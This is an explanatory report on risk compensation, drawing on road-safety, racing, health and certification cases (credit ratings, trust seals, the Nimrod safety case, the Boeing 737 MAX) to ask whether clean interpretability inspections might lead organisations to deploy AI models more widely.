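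These were small experiments, and in some of them the researchers made the equipment fail. They show that attention drops, but not how many crashes this causes on real roads, so they can't be used to calculate an offset fraction. The systems were also simpler than today's, which can steer as well and so leave the driver with even less to do.

### Motor racing

Racing offers cleaner data than public roads. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel explains that researchers can compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather. The organisers also decide what safety equipment everyone uses, so it isn't limited to cautious drivers.

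Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied races from 1972 to 1993 in NASCAR, the American stock car series. They estimated that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. To turn this into an offset fraction, suppose that a driver in a crash is 10% less likely to be hurt, and that 2% more recklessness means 2% more crashes. Injuries then fall to 1.02 × 0.90 = 0.918 of their old level, a drop of 8.2% instead of 10%, so the offset fraction is 0.18.

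New drivers who raced more recklessly could have produced the same pattern. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that Sobel and Nesbit checked for this by looking separately at five drivers with long careers. This group also had more accidents as cars became safer.

Andrew Maness later studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% for each 10% gain in safety. The same calculation as before gives an offset fraction of at most 0.34. New safety equipment, including a neck restraint and softer track walls, led to 3.6% more wrecked vehicles when combined with a redesigned car.

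More wrecks can hurt people whom the equipment doesn't protect. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and increased the risk to spectators and pit crews. An offset fraction that counts only drivers' injuries leaves out these people, who may be worse off even if drivers are safer overall.

Formula One provides the clearest case of full compensation. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is an offset fraction of 1. The estimate covers only eleven seasons and at most a few dozen drivers a year, so a handful of accidents could shift it considerably.

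Potter also found that racing drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash than to changes in their chance of having one. Taxi drivers in Oslo showed the opposite pattern, responding more to better brakes than to airbags. The difference may come from how often each group expects to crash. Racing drivers have to consider what a crash would do to them when deciding whether to attempt a pass, while most people on public roads rarely think about it.

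### Health and sport

Studies have found mixed evidence on whether helmets lead cyclists to take more risks. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, cites one study in which helmets made no difference to speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. In a third, people who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often, though this may have little to do with feeling protected, since people who ride in heavy traffic have more reason to wear one. The review also cites a meta-analysis of injuries, which concluded that helmets had benefited cyclists and found little evidence of harmful side effects. Even if some riders take more risks when they wear a helmet, they don't seem to lose most of the protection.

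People who choose to wear bicycle helmets may differ from those who don't, so Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, ran an experiment that removed the choice. They told participants they were testing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Participants in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, even though no task involved any danger that a helmet could reduce. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety. If they are right, protection against one danger could make people bolder about others. But laboratory scores are weak evidence about decisions in traffic, and they can't be used to estimate an offset fraction.

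Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medication that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some users have sex without condoms more often after starting it. If the drug cuts the chance of infection in each risky encounter by 90%, a moderate increase in such encounters would leave most of the protection intact. But the drug doesn't prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so having sex without condoms more often raises the risk of catching those. Similarly, an interpretability method that detects deception doesn't protect against model errors that involve no deception.

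A drop in condom use among people taking PrEP doesn't prove that the drug caused it, because people may start taking PrEP when they already intend to stop using condoms. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of how researchers have applied risk compensation to the drug, also distinguishes compensation from disinhibition. Someone who compensates accepts a certain level of risk in exchange for a benefit, whereas someone who is disinhibited, for instance by alcohol, has stopped caring about the risk. Better information might change the behaviour of someone who is compensating, but not of someone who is disinhibited. Circumcision also lowers the chance of catching HIV, but across 15 studies of men who have sex with men, circumcised men were no more likely than uncircumcised men to skip condoms or have several partners.

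Some people become more careful when they adopt a safety measure. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study of delivery drivers in which both groups met a safe-driving target, but only those who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. They think that choosing a precaution leads people to be more careful in other ways too. They also report that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors without having to kept further away from others. This is weaker evidence, because cautious people would probably have done both anyway. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone else who was wearing a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

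A safety measure can also fail because it is a nuisance. Winston and colleagues mention childproof medicine caps, which some people leave off because they are hard to open. The economist Kip Viscusi studied these caps and coined the term "lulling effect" for the way safety devices can make people less careful. A parent who leaves the cap off because it is hard to open hasn't necessarily been lulled, but a child can now get into the bottle more easily than if it had an ordinary cap screwed on.

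### What separates strong cases from weak ones

In a 2000 lecture, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions for risk compensation. People must notice the safety measure. It must affect them, by changing how a task feels or how safe they think they are. They must have a reason to take more risk, and they must be free to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, compensation is unlikely.

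The four conditions explain much of the evidence. A taxi driver notices antilock brakes, feels them work, earns more by driving faster and works without close supervision. By contrast, a driver with stability control may never have heard of it and feels nothing until the car skids. The conditions are less useful for predicting how much people will compensate. NASCAR and Formula One drivers meet all four, yet estimates of how much they compensate range from 0.18 to 1.

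Rune Elvik, another road-safety researcher, proposed six factors that affect how much people compensate, two of which are relevant here. Elvik expects people to compensate more if they were already holding back because of the danger. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when it is widened. This is the same idea as restraint in Trammell's model. Elvik also expects people to compensate more for larger safety improvements, though larger improvements are harder to cancel out.

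### Would an organisation deploying AI meet the conditions?

An organisation will usually notice an interpretability check, because somebody has to carry it out or pay for it. A vendor with a clean result also has good reason to advertise it. But engineers can use the same methods to fix a model without announcing it. Hospitals that don't know about the fix can't respond by taking more risks, although the vendor still can.

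The second condition is harder to judge. A taxi driver can feel good brakes many times a day, but nobody on a hospital ward will notice the chance of a serious failure drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The hospital's board has to rely on what the vendor or its own staff tell it, so it could become more confident after a check that achieved nothing, like the drivers who wrongly thought they had stability control. The doctors who use the model every day are more like the drivers with adaptive cruise control. They might keep using the model on the same number of patients but check its scores less carefully, and the hospital's usage figures would not show the change.

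Most organisations have some reason to take more risk. A vendor can sell to more hospitals, and a hospital can save staff time by using the model on more wards. But if a hospital kept the model out of intensive care because the software didn't work with the ward's equipment, a good explanation of the model gives the hospital no reason to change that decision.

Organisations also face tighter control than most drivers, through regulators, contracts and internal committees. Hedlund's reasoning implies that this should reduce risk compensation. But a committee may require a clean inspection before it allows wider use of a model, whereas drivers don't get a higher speed limit for wearing a seat belt. In that case, the committee restricts wider use only until the model passes. A rule that limits a model to three hospital wards for its first year, whatever the inspection finds, would work more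 like a speed limit.

### Where a company differs from a driver

A driver who takes more risk can die as a result, but much of the harm from a company's AI model falls on other people. They are more like NASCAR's spectators and pit crews, who bear part of the risk without choosing how anyone drives.

Companies can also increase their exposure much further than drivers can. A driver has one car and limited time to drive it, but a software company can supply ten times as many customers with copies of the same model. If a 10% gain in safety led a company to double the use of its model, the offset fraction would be 9, compared with 0.18 in Sobel and Nesbit's NASCAR study. The small offsets found in some driving studies are therefore weak evidence that the effect on AI deployment would be small too.

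A driver feels the brakes, judges the danger and decides how fast to go, but a company may split these tasks between a researcher who inspects the model, a manager who summarises the findings and a committee that decides where to sell it. The researcher's doubts may not reach the committee, so the company may take more risk even though the person who knows most about the model feels no safer. Companies could limit this risk in a way few drivers would, by writing down their deployment plans before the inspection and having outsiders check that they follow them.

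Finally, the companies that adopt interpretability first may be unusual, as the first buyers of airbags were. Some will be more careful than their rivals and may extend that care to other decisions, like the delivery drivers who set their own target. This would make risk compensation look smaller than it is. Others may order an inspection because they have already decided to expand and want support for it, much as some people start PrEP because they already plan to stop using condoms. Including these companies would make risk compensation look larger than it is. Neither group would show how a company behaves when a regulator requires an inspection it didn't want.

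## Why do researchers disagree about the size of the effect?

Much of the disagreement over how far riskier driving offsets the benefit of safety rules starts with one study, Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Researchers have reworked its figures ever since, and their answers range from a complete offset to none. They disagree mainly about how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody could observe.

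### What Peltzman found

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several new safety features in cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. According to the Cato Institute, supporters of the seat belt standards predicted the death rate among car occupants would drop by 10 to 25% by 1972.

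Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20% higher without the new devices. That is equivalent to the devices cutting deaths by about 17%, for example from 60,000 a year to 50,000. These studies assumed that people would not drive differently in a safer car.

Peltzman tested this by forecasting how many people would have died if the rules had never existed, using an equation that linked the death rate to conditions such as income and the number of young drivers. Actual deaths were about as high as the forecast. In the example, that means 60,000 people died rather than 50,000, so the offset fraction is about 1. Peltzman's most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

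The harm also seemed to have shifted in the yearly figures. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman thought that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", such as speed and thrills, so when a crash is less likely to kill them, they drive more intensely and people outside the car bear some of the harm. However, this shift appeared only when he compared different years, not different places.

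LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, uses a small model to show how compensation could be complete. A driver chooses a level of risk, x, between 0 and 1. With safety equipment of quality S, that risk buys a driving intensity of Sx, so equipment that is twice as good lets the driver go twice as hard at the same risk. In the simplest version, the driver picks the x that maximises

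(1 − x) × Sx

Since S only multiplies the whole expression, the best x is 0.5 however good the equipment is. The result changes if extra intensity brings less and less enjoyment, so that the driver maximises (1 − x) × (1 − e^(−Sx)). Doubling S from 1 to 2 then lowers the chosen risk from 0.44 to 0.40. If the driver had kept to the same intensity, the risk would have halved to 0.22, so the offset fraction is about 0.8. Both drivers are behaving sensibly, and only data can show which one is more like real people.

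Some economists accepted the study quickly. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring magazine profile, describes a 1975 conference where forty professors of law and economics discussed the study and criticised only the general limits of this kind of statistics. Peltzman's own wording was sometimes more careful. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer version published that December, describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", a much weaker claim than a complete offset.

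### How the estimate changed

Critics first challenged the forecast. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains an attack on the method and a reply. Joksch rebuilt the equations for yearly deaths and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Some variables seemed arbitrary, some were correlated with each other, and important factors were missing. The equations also gave young drivers a role that didn't match their actual involvement in accidents.

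A small error in such a forecast can look like a large change in behaviour. Suppose the death rate would have fallen by 2% a year without the rules, but the equation predicts 3%. After seven years the forecast is about 7% too low. If the devices cut deaths by a sixth and everyone drives as before, the study will still report an offset fraction of 0.37.

A simple graph can't settle the matter either. US deaths per registered vehicle show no drop after the 1966 safety act, according to the traffic-safety text at Science Serving Society. But rules for new cars take years to reach most of the cars on the road. If owners replaced a tenth of all cars each year, the expected 17% benefit would grow by less than two percentage points a year, which would be hard to see in a death rate that was already changing.

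Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both Peltzman's data and the model. Robertson argued that the death rates grouped too many kinds of deaths together and that some of the proxy measures were unsuitable. For example, more motorcyclists die when more people ride motorcycles, even if car drivers are no more reckless. After Robertson changed the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the proxies that distorted it, the results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. Robertson also concluded that regulation had not affected pedestrian deaths.

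By the mid-1980s several economists had also found less than a complete offset. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly changed its result. Their own analysis of death rates implied that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, made new estimates from yearly data and found some compensation but much larger engineering benefits, which would put the offset fraction above 0 but well below 1. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no offset.

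The estimates then rose again. In *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) added repair costs and people's perception of danger to the model. Repair costs matter because a driver who feels safe from injury may still want to avoid an expensive dent. They found a substantial offset, but the estimate was imprecise and depended on the mathematical form of the equation. They expected seat belt mandates, combined with looser speed limits, to reduce deaths only modestly.

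Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, addressed Joksch's complaint about missing factors by using data on 2,627 US counties from 1970 and 1980. Observing each county twice let Keeler test whether unmeasured differences between counties were distorting the results, and they were. After correcting for this, Keeler found no significant effect of the safety-device rules on deaths, and took this as some support for compensation. The support is weak, because an estimate that isn't significantly different from zero may also be compatible with a useful reduction in deaths.

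In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" that an undergraduate would now have to redo. He still defended the idea behind it, and said that critics accept the theory but dispute how large the response is in particular cases. The interview describes more frequent but milder accidents that left driver deaths unchanged, whereas the 1975 paper reported fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them.

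### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws gave researchers a better test than the federal car standards because US states passed them at different times. Researchers could compare a state that had just passed a law with one that had none, to estimate what might have happened without the law. Pedestrians and cyclists provide a separate check, since a driver's belt can affect them only by changing how the driver behaves.

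Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data from every state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Earlier studies had often compared belt use directly with deaths. But people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belt use appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav think this explains why some later work by Garbacz, unlike the 1985 paper, seemed to support compensation.

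To deal with the problem, they first compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, such as bad weather. Then they used only the variation in belt use that the laws explained. They argue that the timing of a law depended mostly on politics, such as whether the governor's agenda left room for it, and not on recent deaths. The table shows how the estimates changed.

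| Method | Change in deaths inside cars when belt use rises by 1% | Change in deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all states directly | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Compare each state with itself | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Also use only changes explained by laws | −0.13% | −0.04%, not statistically significant |

Seat belts appear to increase deaths among both drivers and pedestrians under the first method, but under the last they save drivers and have no clear effect on anyone else. Cohen and Einav therefore found no significant evidence of compensation. They also found no significant effect on the number of accidents in a smaller set of data from 17 states.

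In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 9% where a law let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, which didn't fit their other results. The rise disappeared in another version, and belt use itself didn't explain it, so they doubted that it was compensation but offered no other explanation.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising national seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. In the formula, those figures give an offset fraction of 0.46 to 0.73. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how the government had estimated the effect of belts, not to riskier driving.

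Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced this work and added 22 years of data. They used a newer statistical method because the older one can give wrong estimates when a law's effect grows over time or differs between states. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most estimates for people outside cars showed no clear effect. But when the researchers weighted states by population, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement, as risk compensation would predict.

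### What the records leave out

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) say that most car safety research can't answer the question. Both worked on the Washington State airbag study, so they have long argued that drivers compensate.

Their main complaint is that police crash reports leave out every trip that ended safely, so the reports alone can't show whether a device makes crashes more likely. Suppose 1,000 crashes a year kill 100 people. A new device halves the chance of dying in a crash, but drivers take more risks and crash 1,500 times, killing 75 people. A researcher who looks only at crashes will report that the device cut the risk of death by 50%, when the extra crashes cancelled half of that benefit and deaths fell by 25%.

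Some records are even more selective. The economist Steven Levitt studied child safety seats using a national database that includes only crashes in which somebody died. If a seat saves the only person who would have died, the crash never enters the database. Levitt corrected for this and still found that child seats were no better than ordinary seat belts at preventing deaths among children aged two to six.

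Cautious people also tend to choose safer equipment, as the first airbag buyers did, and comparing people in the same car doesn't remove this bias. One well-known method compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same crash, but it doesn't measure whether the belt made the crash more likely. Cars carrying one belted and one unbelted person may also be unusual.

Experiments let researchers control who gets the equipment, but they are less realistic than ordinary driving. Tests with crash dummies can't show whether people take more risks when they are better protected. In a simulator, people may drive more boldly than usual because they can't get hurt, or more calmly because they have no destination to reach. Cameras in ordinary cars record real trips, though people may drive better when they know they are being watched, and the most reckless drivers may not volunteer.

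Maheshri and Winston prefer statewide totals, which include everyone who drove safely. They point out that crash tests and crash reports suggest seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of statewide totals suggest about 10%. They attribute much of this gap to risk compensation and to cautious people being more likely to wear belts.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. The larger one is the reduction in a person's risk from wearing a belt, and the smaller one is the reduction in total deaths when more people wear them. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 30% of people wore belts in states without a law, and a strictly enforced law raised use by 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, deaths inside cars should then fall by about 11%. The 5 to 9% fall that Anderson and colleagues found gives an offset fraction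 of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

Even this may overstate how much drivers compensate by taking more risks. Risk-averse people are more likely to obey a seat belt law, and they were already less likely to crash, so putting belts on them saves fewer lives than putting belts on average drivers would. This could explain part of the shortfall even if nobody drove differently.

Maheshri and Winston also note that US belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They find it hard to think of another change that could have hidden a large benefit from belts. But people drove more miles over much of that period, and LibreTexts mentions phone use as a suspected cause of more recent deaths. This comparison has the same weakness as Peltzman's forecast, since nobody knows how many people would have died if belt use had stayed at 70%.

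State totals are also limited because they can show that a law saved lives without showing which drivers it saved or whether the others changed how they drove.

### How to read a result of zero

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether drivers compensate for safety devices by taking more risks, in both cases from effects that were not statistically significant. Keeler found no clear benefit from the devices and saw this as a sign that drivers had compensated. Cohen and Einav found no clear harm to people outside cars and saw this as a sign that drivers had not.

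Perhaps the effect is just small, and the seat belt evidence gives some idea of how small. Cohen and Einav's estimate for people outside cars is uncertain, but a 1% rise in belt use is unlikely to increase their deaths by more than about 0.2%, which is 10 more on top of roughly 5,000 a year. The same rise would save about 47 of the roughly 35,000 people who die inside cars. So even near the top of the range, the extra deaths outside cars would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved.

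Compensation could also be slow or hidden. Maheshri and Winston suggest that a driver who feels safer in a seat belt might decide to go out in a snowstorm. If the car slides into a ditch, the driver may die but no pedestrian will, so a count of deaths outside cars would miss the added risk. A study that follows drivers for only a few months could also miss changes in habits that take years.

In their main estimates, Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit of strict seat belt laws grew over time. Deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the year a law took effect, and 8 to 9% lower after four years or more. If drivers compensated more as they got used to belts, the benefit should have shrunk. This is evidence against slow compensation for seat belts, or at least against compensation large enough to outweigh whatever made the laws more effective. It is weaker evidence about equipment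 that drivers can feel working, such as the antilock brakes in the taxi studies.

### How to measure the effect for AI

A study of interpretability would face the same difficulty as Peltzman's did, because AI use may grow whether or not anyone inspects the models. But organisations that use AI could keep much better records than drivers do. The design below borrows from the road-safety work.

Researchers would first need to know where each model is used, how often, and how much harm a failure could do there. A single total for all uses would not show that a bank had moved a model from personal loans to business lending. They would also need to know how closely people check the model's output, such as whether nurses may act on a sepsis score without asking a doctor.

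To measure the effect, researchers would also need the number of incidents per use, which means counting the uses that went well. A list of AI accidents leaves those out, so if accidents double, the model may have got worse or people may be using it twice as much. Researchers should also count harm to everyone affected, such as loan applicants and patients, not only losses to the company that bought the model.

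The hardest thing to record is what an organisation would have decided without the inspection. Before seeing the result, a release committee could write down where it plans to allow the model, and outsiders could keep a copy. If the committee planned to approve three hospital wards and then approves twelve after a clean result, the nine extra wards are a first estimate of its response to the inspection. But a committee that expects a clean result may deliberately write down a modest plan, or may already have become bolder because it knows an inspection is coming.

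An experiment with random timing would help measure the effect. Outside inspectors could examine every model and choose at random whether the committee sees each clean result before or after its decision. Models in both groups would have passed the same check, so any difference in approvals beyond chance would come from the committee knowing the result. The inspectors would report any fault at once, so the experiment wouldn't require anyone to release a model with a known fault.

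Researchers could measure the effect on harm as well as on decisions by introducing an inspection method in stages. Maheshri and Winston describe a similar approach for driver-assistance systems, which carmakers added at different times to otherwise identical versions of the same car. Suppose a health authority runs a sepsis model at 40 hospitals, each with its own copy, and picks 20 at random to have their copies inspected in the first year. Each hospital initially uses the model on 10,000 patients a year. After a year, the hospitals with inspected copies each use it on 15,000 patients a year, and the others on 12,000.

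The inspection therefore raised use by a factor of 15/12, or 1.25. If it also led to repairs that cut the failure rate by 20%, harm at the inspected hospitals is 1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00 times what it would have been without the inspection, so the offset fraction is 1. Someone who looked only at the inspected hospitals would attribute all of the growth, from 10,000 to 15,000, to the inspection and get an offset fraction of 2.

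The authority itself would have to choose the order, since the first hospitals to volunteer might be unusual. It would also need to stop the vendor from advertising the first clean results to hospitals still waiting, because those hospitals might then expand their use of the model too, making the effect look smaller. To separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of repair, it could give two groups of hospitals the same repaired model but at first send the inspection report to only one group.

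A third design would test the people who approve AI systems. Researchers could give hospital managers, credit officers and staff at AI companies files on several models, and choose at random which files include a clean result from an interpretability check. Each approver would set limits on use, such as the number of wards that may use the model or the largest loan it may decide alone. Some files could describe a check that catches most faults, and others a check that misses most of them. If a clean result leads approvers to loosen the limits equally in both cases, they are not considering how good the check is.

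This would be quick and cheap, but it could have the same weakness as a driving simulator, because nobody gets hurt when an approver makes a bad choice on paper. Researchers could make it more realistic by using decisions an organisation is about to make anyway, starting with low-stakes tools, and by applying the chosen limits.

In any of these designs, changes in use would be much easier to detect than changes in serious harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 2,000, a study needs about 47,000 uses in each group. To detect the same halving from 1 in 100,000, it needs about 4.7 million. Real studies would need more because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same situations, so a thousand uses at one hospital provide less information than a thousand unrelated uses.

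The study would also have to last long enough for organisations to respond. A hospital may need a year to buy more licences and train staff, and by then the vendor may have replaced the inspected model. Researchers should therefore follow the hospitals as well as the model, because a clean result for one version may make a hospital more willing to accept the next.

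## What happened when other industries relied on safety certificates?

Few hospital boards or regulators will look inside an AI model themselves. Most will rely on someone else's verdict, as investors, internet users, air forces and airlines have long done with other products. A wrong verdict can lead people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, which is risk compensation based on false assurance. It can also leave them unaware of a risk they would have taken anyway.

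### Credit ratings on mortgage securities

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and divided each pool into slices that gave investors a right to the repayments. Investors in the top slice were repaid first, and those in the bottom slices took the first losses. The banks selling the slices paid rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to grade them, with triple-A as the best grade.

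A triple-A rating let banks sell securities to buyers they could not otherwise have reached. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official US inquiry, concluded that nobody could have sold the securities at the heart of the crisis without the credit rating agencies' approval. Some banks, insurers and pension funds had to hold highly rated assets by law, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a US Senate inquiry. Foreign investors also bought the securities because they wanted something almost as safe as US government debt.

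The lower slices were harder to sell, so banks gathered them from many pools and divided them again. The agencies then gave triple-A grades to the top slices of these new securities, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes. This can work if the original slices fail independently. Suppose a bank combines ten slices from different pools, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the new top slice loses money only if at least five of them fail. If the failures are independent, the top slice has about a 1 in 600 chance of losing money. If all ten fail together whenever house prices fall across the country, the chance is 1 in 10.

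House prices fell across the country. Moody's downgraded more than 5,000 mortgage securities in 2007, The New York Times reported, and the two largest rating agencies eventually cut most of their triple-A grades on such securities to junk.

Part of this was plain error, since Moody's used flawed computer models and had too few staff. But the Senate inquiry found that analysts at both agencies knew the mortgage market was getting riskier. The agencies had little financial reason to act on this, because stricter grades would have lost them business. The combined annual revenue of the three largest agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

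The ratings also seem to have increased risk-taking. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Lenders made loans they knew the borrowers couldn't afford, because everyone along the chain expected to pass the risk to someone else. The Senate inquiry concluded that accurate ratings might have discouraged investors and slowed the business.

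Some firms, however, checked samples of the loans they were buying, found that many fell below their own standards, and sold them to investors anyway. These firms benefited from the ratings because investors trusted them to be accurate. Low interest rates and weak regulation also contributed to the boom, so there is no reliable way to estimate how much of the damage the ratings caused.

### Website trust seals

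In the 2000s, a website could buy a seal to show visitors that it was trustworthy. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, charged sites up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. It used data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised as a board member. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware.

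Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. One company with the seal made advertising software that was installed on people's computers without their consent and disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal. Giving an email address to another site with the seal led to 485 junk messages a week.

A seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

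Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the worst sites were the most eager to get a seal and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. TRUSTe relied mostly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and revoked only two seals in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it received from 2003 onwards led it to require any change. A vendor with a doubtful AI model would likewise have a lot to gain from an inspection that was easy to pass.

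In 1998, the first few dozen sites with the seal all seem to have been trustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit until visitors caught on. This history is less certain than the main comparison, because Edelman judged past members by how their sites behaved later.

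TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman first circulated them, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful site had to make changes first. This is compatible with Edelman's result, since the process could have improved every site that went through it and still attracted sites that were worse than average. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict, such as spyware, but visitors who saw a general promise of trust may not have known the rules left these out.

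A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. That is too few to show that the seal worked, and among sites with web forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than those without it. The extra checking led to a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

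The study is much better evidence of TRUSTe's errors than of added risk-taking, because it measured the sites and not their visitors. One site did report more registrations after displaying the seal, and hundreds of firms kept paying for theirs, which suggests that seals attracted customers. In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. If the seals helped delay regulation, they may have left people less protected even on sites without one.

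### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire dated back as far as 1969.

A year earlier, the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. A safety case is a document meant to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that they are under control. The ministry paid the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to do most of the work, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

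In that inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, while giving its customer the impression that the job was done. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's own team didn't read them carefully either, and later classified the fire hazard as tolerable.

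On paper, the safety case supported keeping the fleet in service, but it probably didn't lead to much extra flying. The RAF was already using Nimrods heavily before the safety case was finished, and this aircraft was still in service mainly because its replacement was late. People already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so their confidence didn't come from the safety case. The certifiers' error did harm because they missed the best chance to find and fix the fault. The safety case may also have displaced some other scrutiny, since the ministry and its adviser both left the careful work to BAE Systems.

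In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that very few people at the Nimrods' home base even knew the safety case existed. He still considered safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the services and their regulator to write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" so that writers would look for reasons an aircraft might be unsafe. By the same reasoning, an interpretability report could begin with the faults its methods might miss.

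### The Boeing 737 MAX

A government regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf did part of the checking. In March 2017, the FAA approved the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, and airlines started carrying passengers on it two months later. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

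In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor and kept its existence from pilots. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

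In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated. Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

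Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the US Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and its arrangement with Boeing didn't ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were independent enough.

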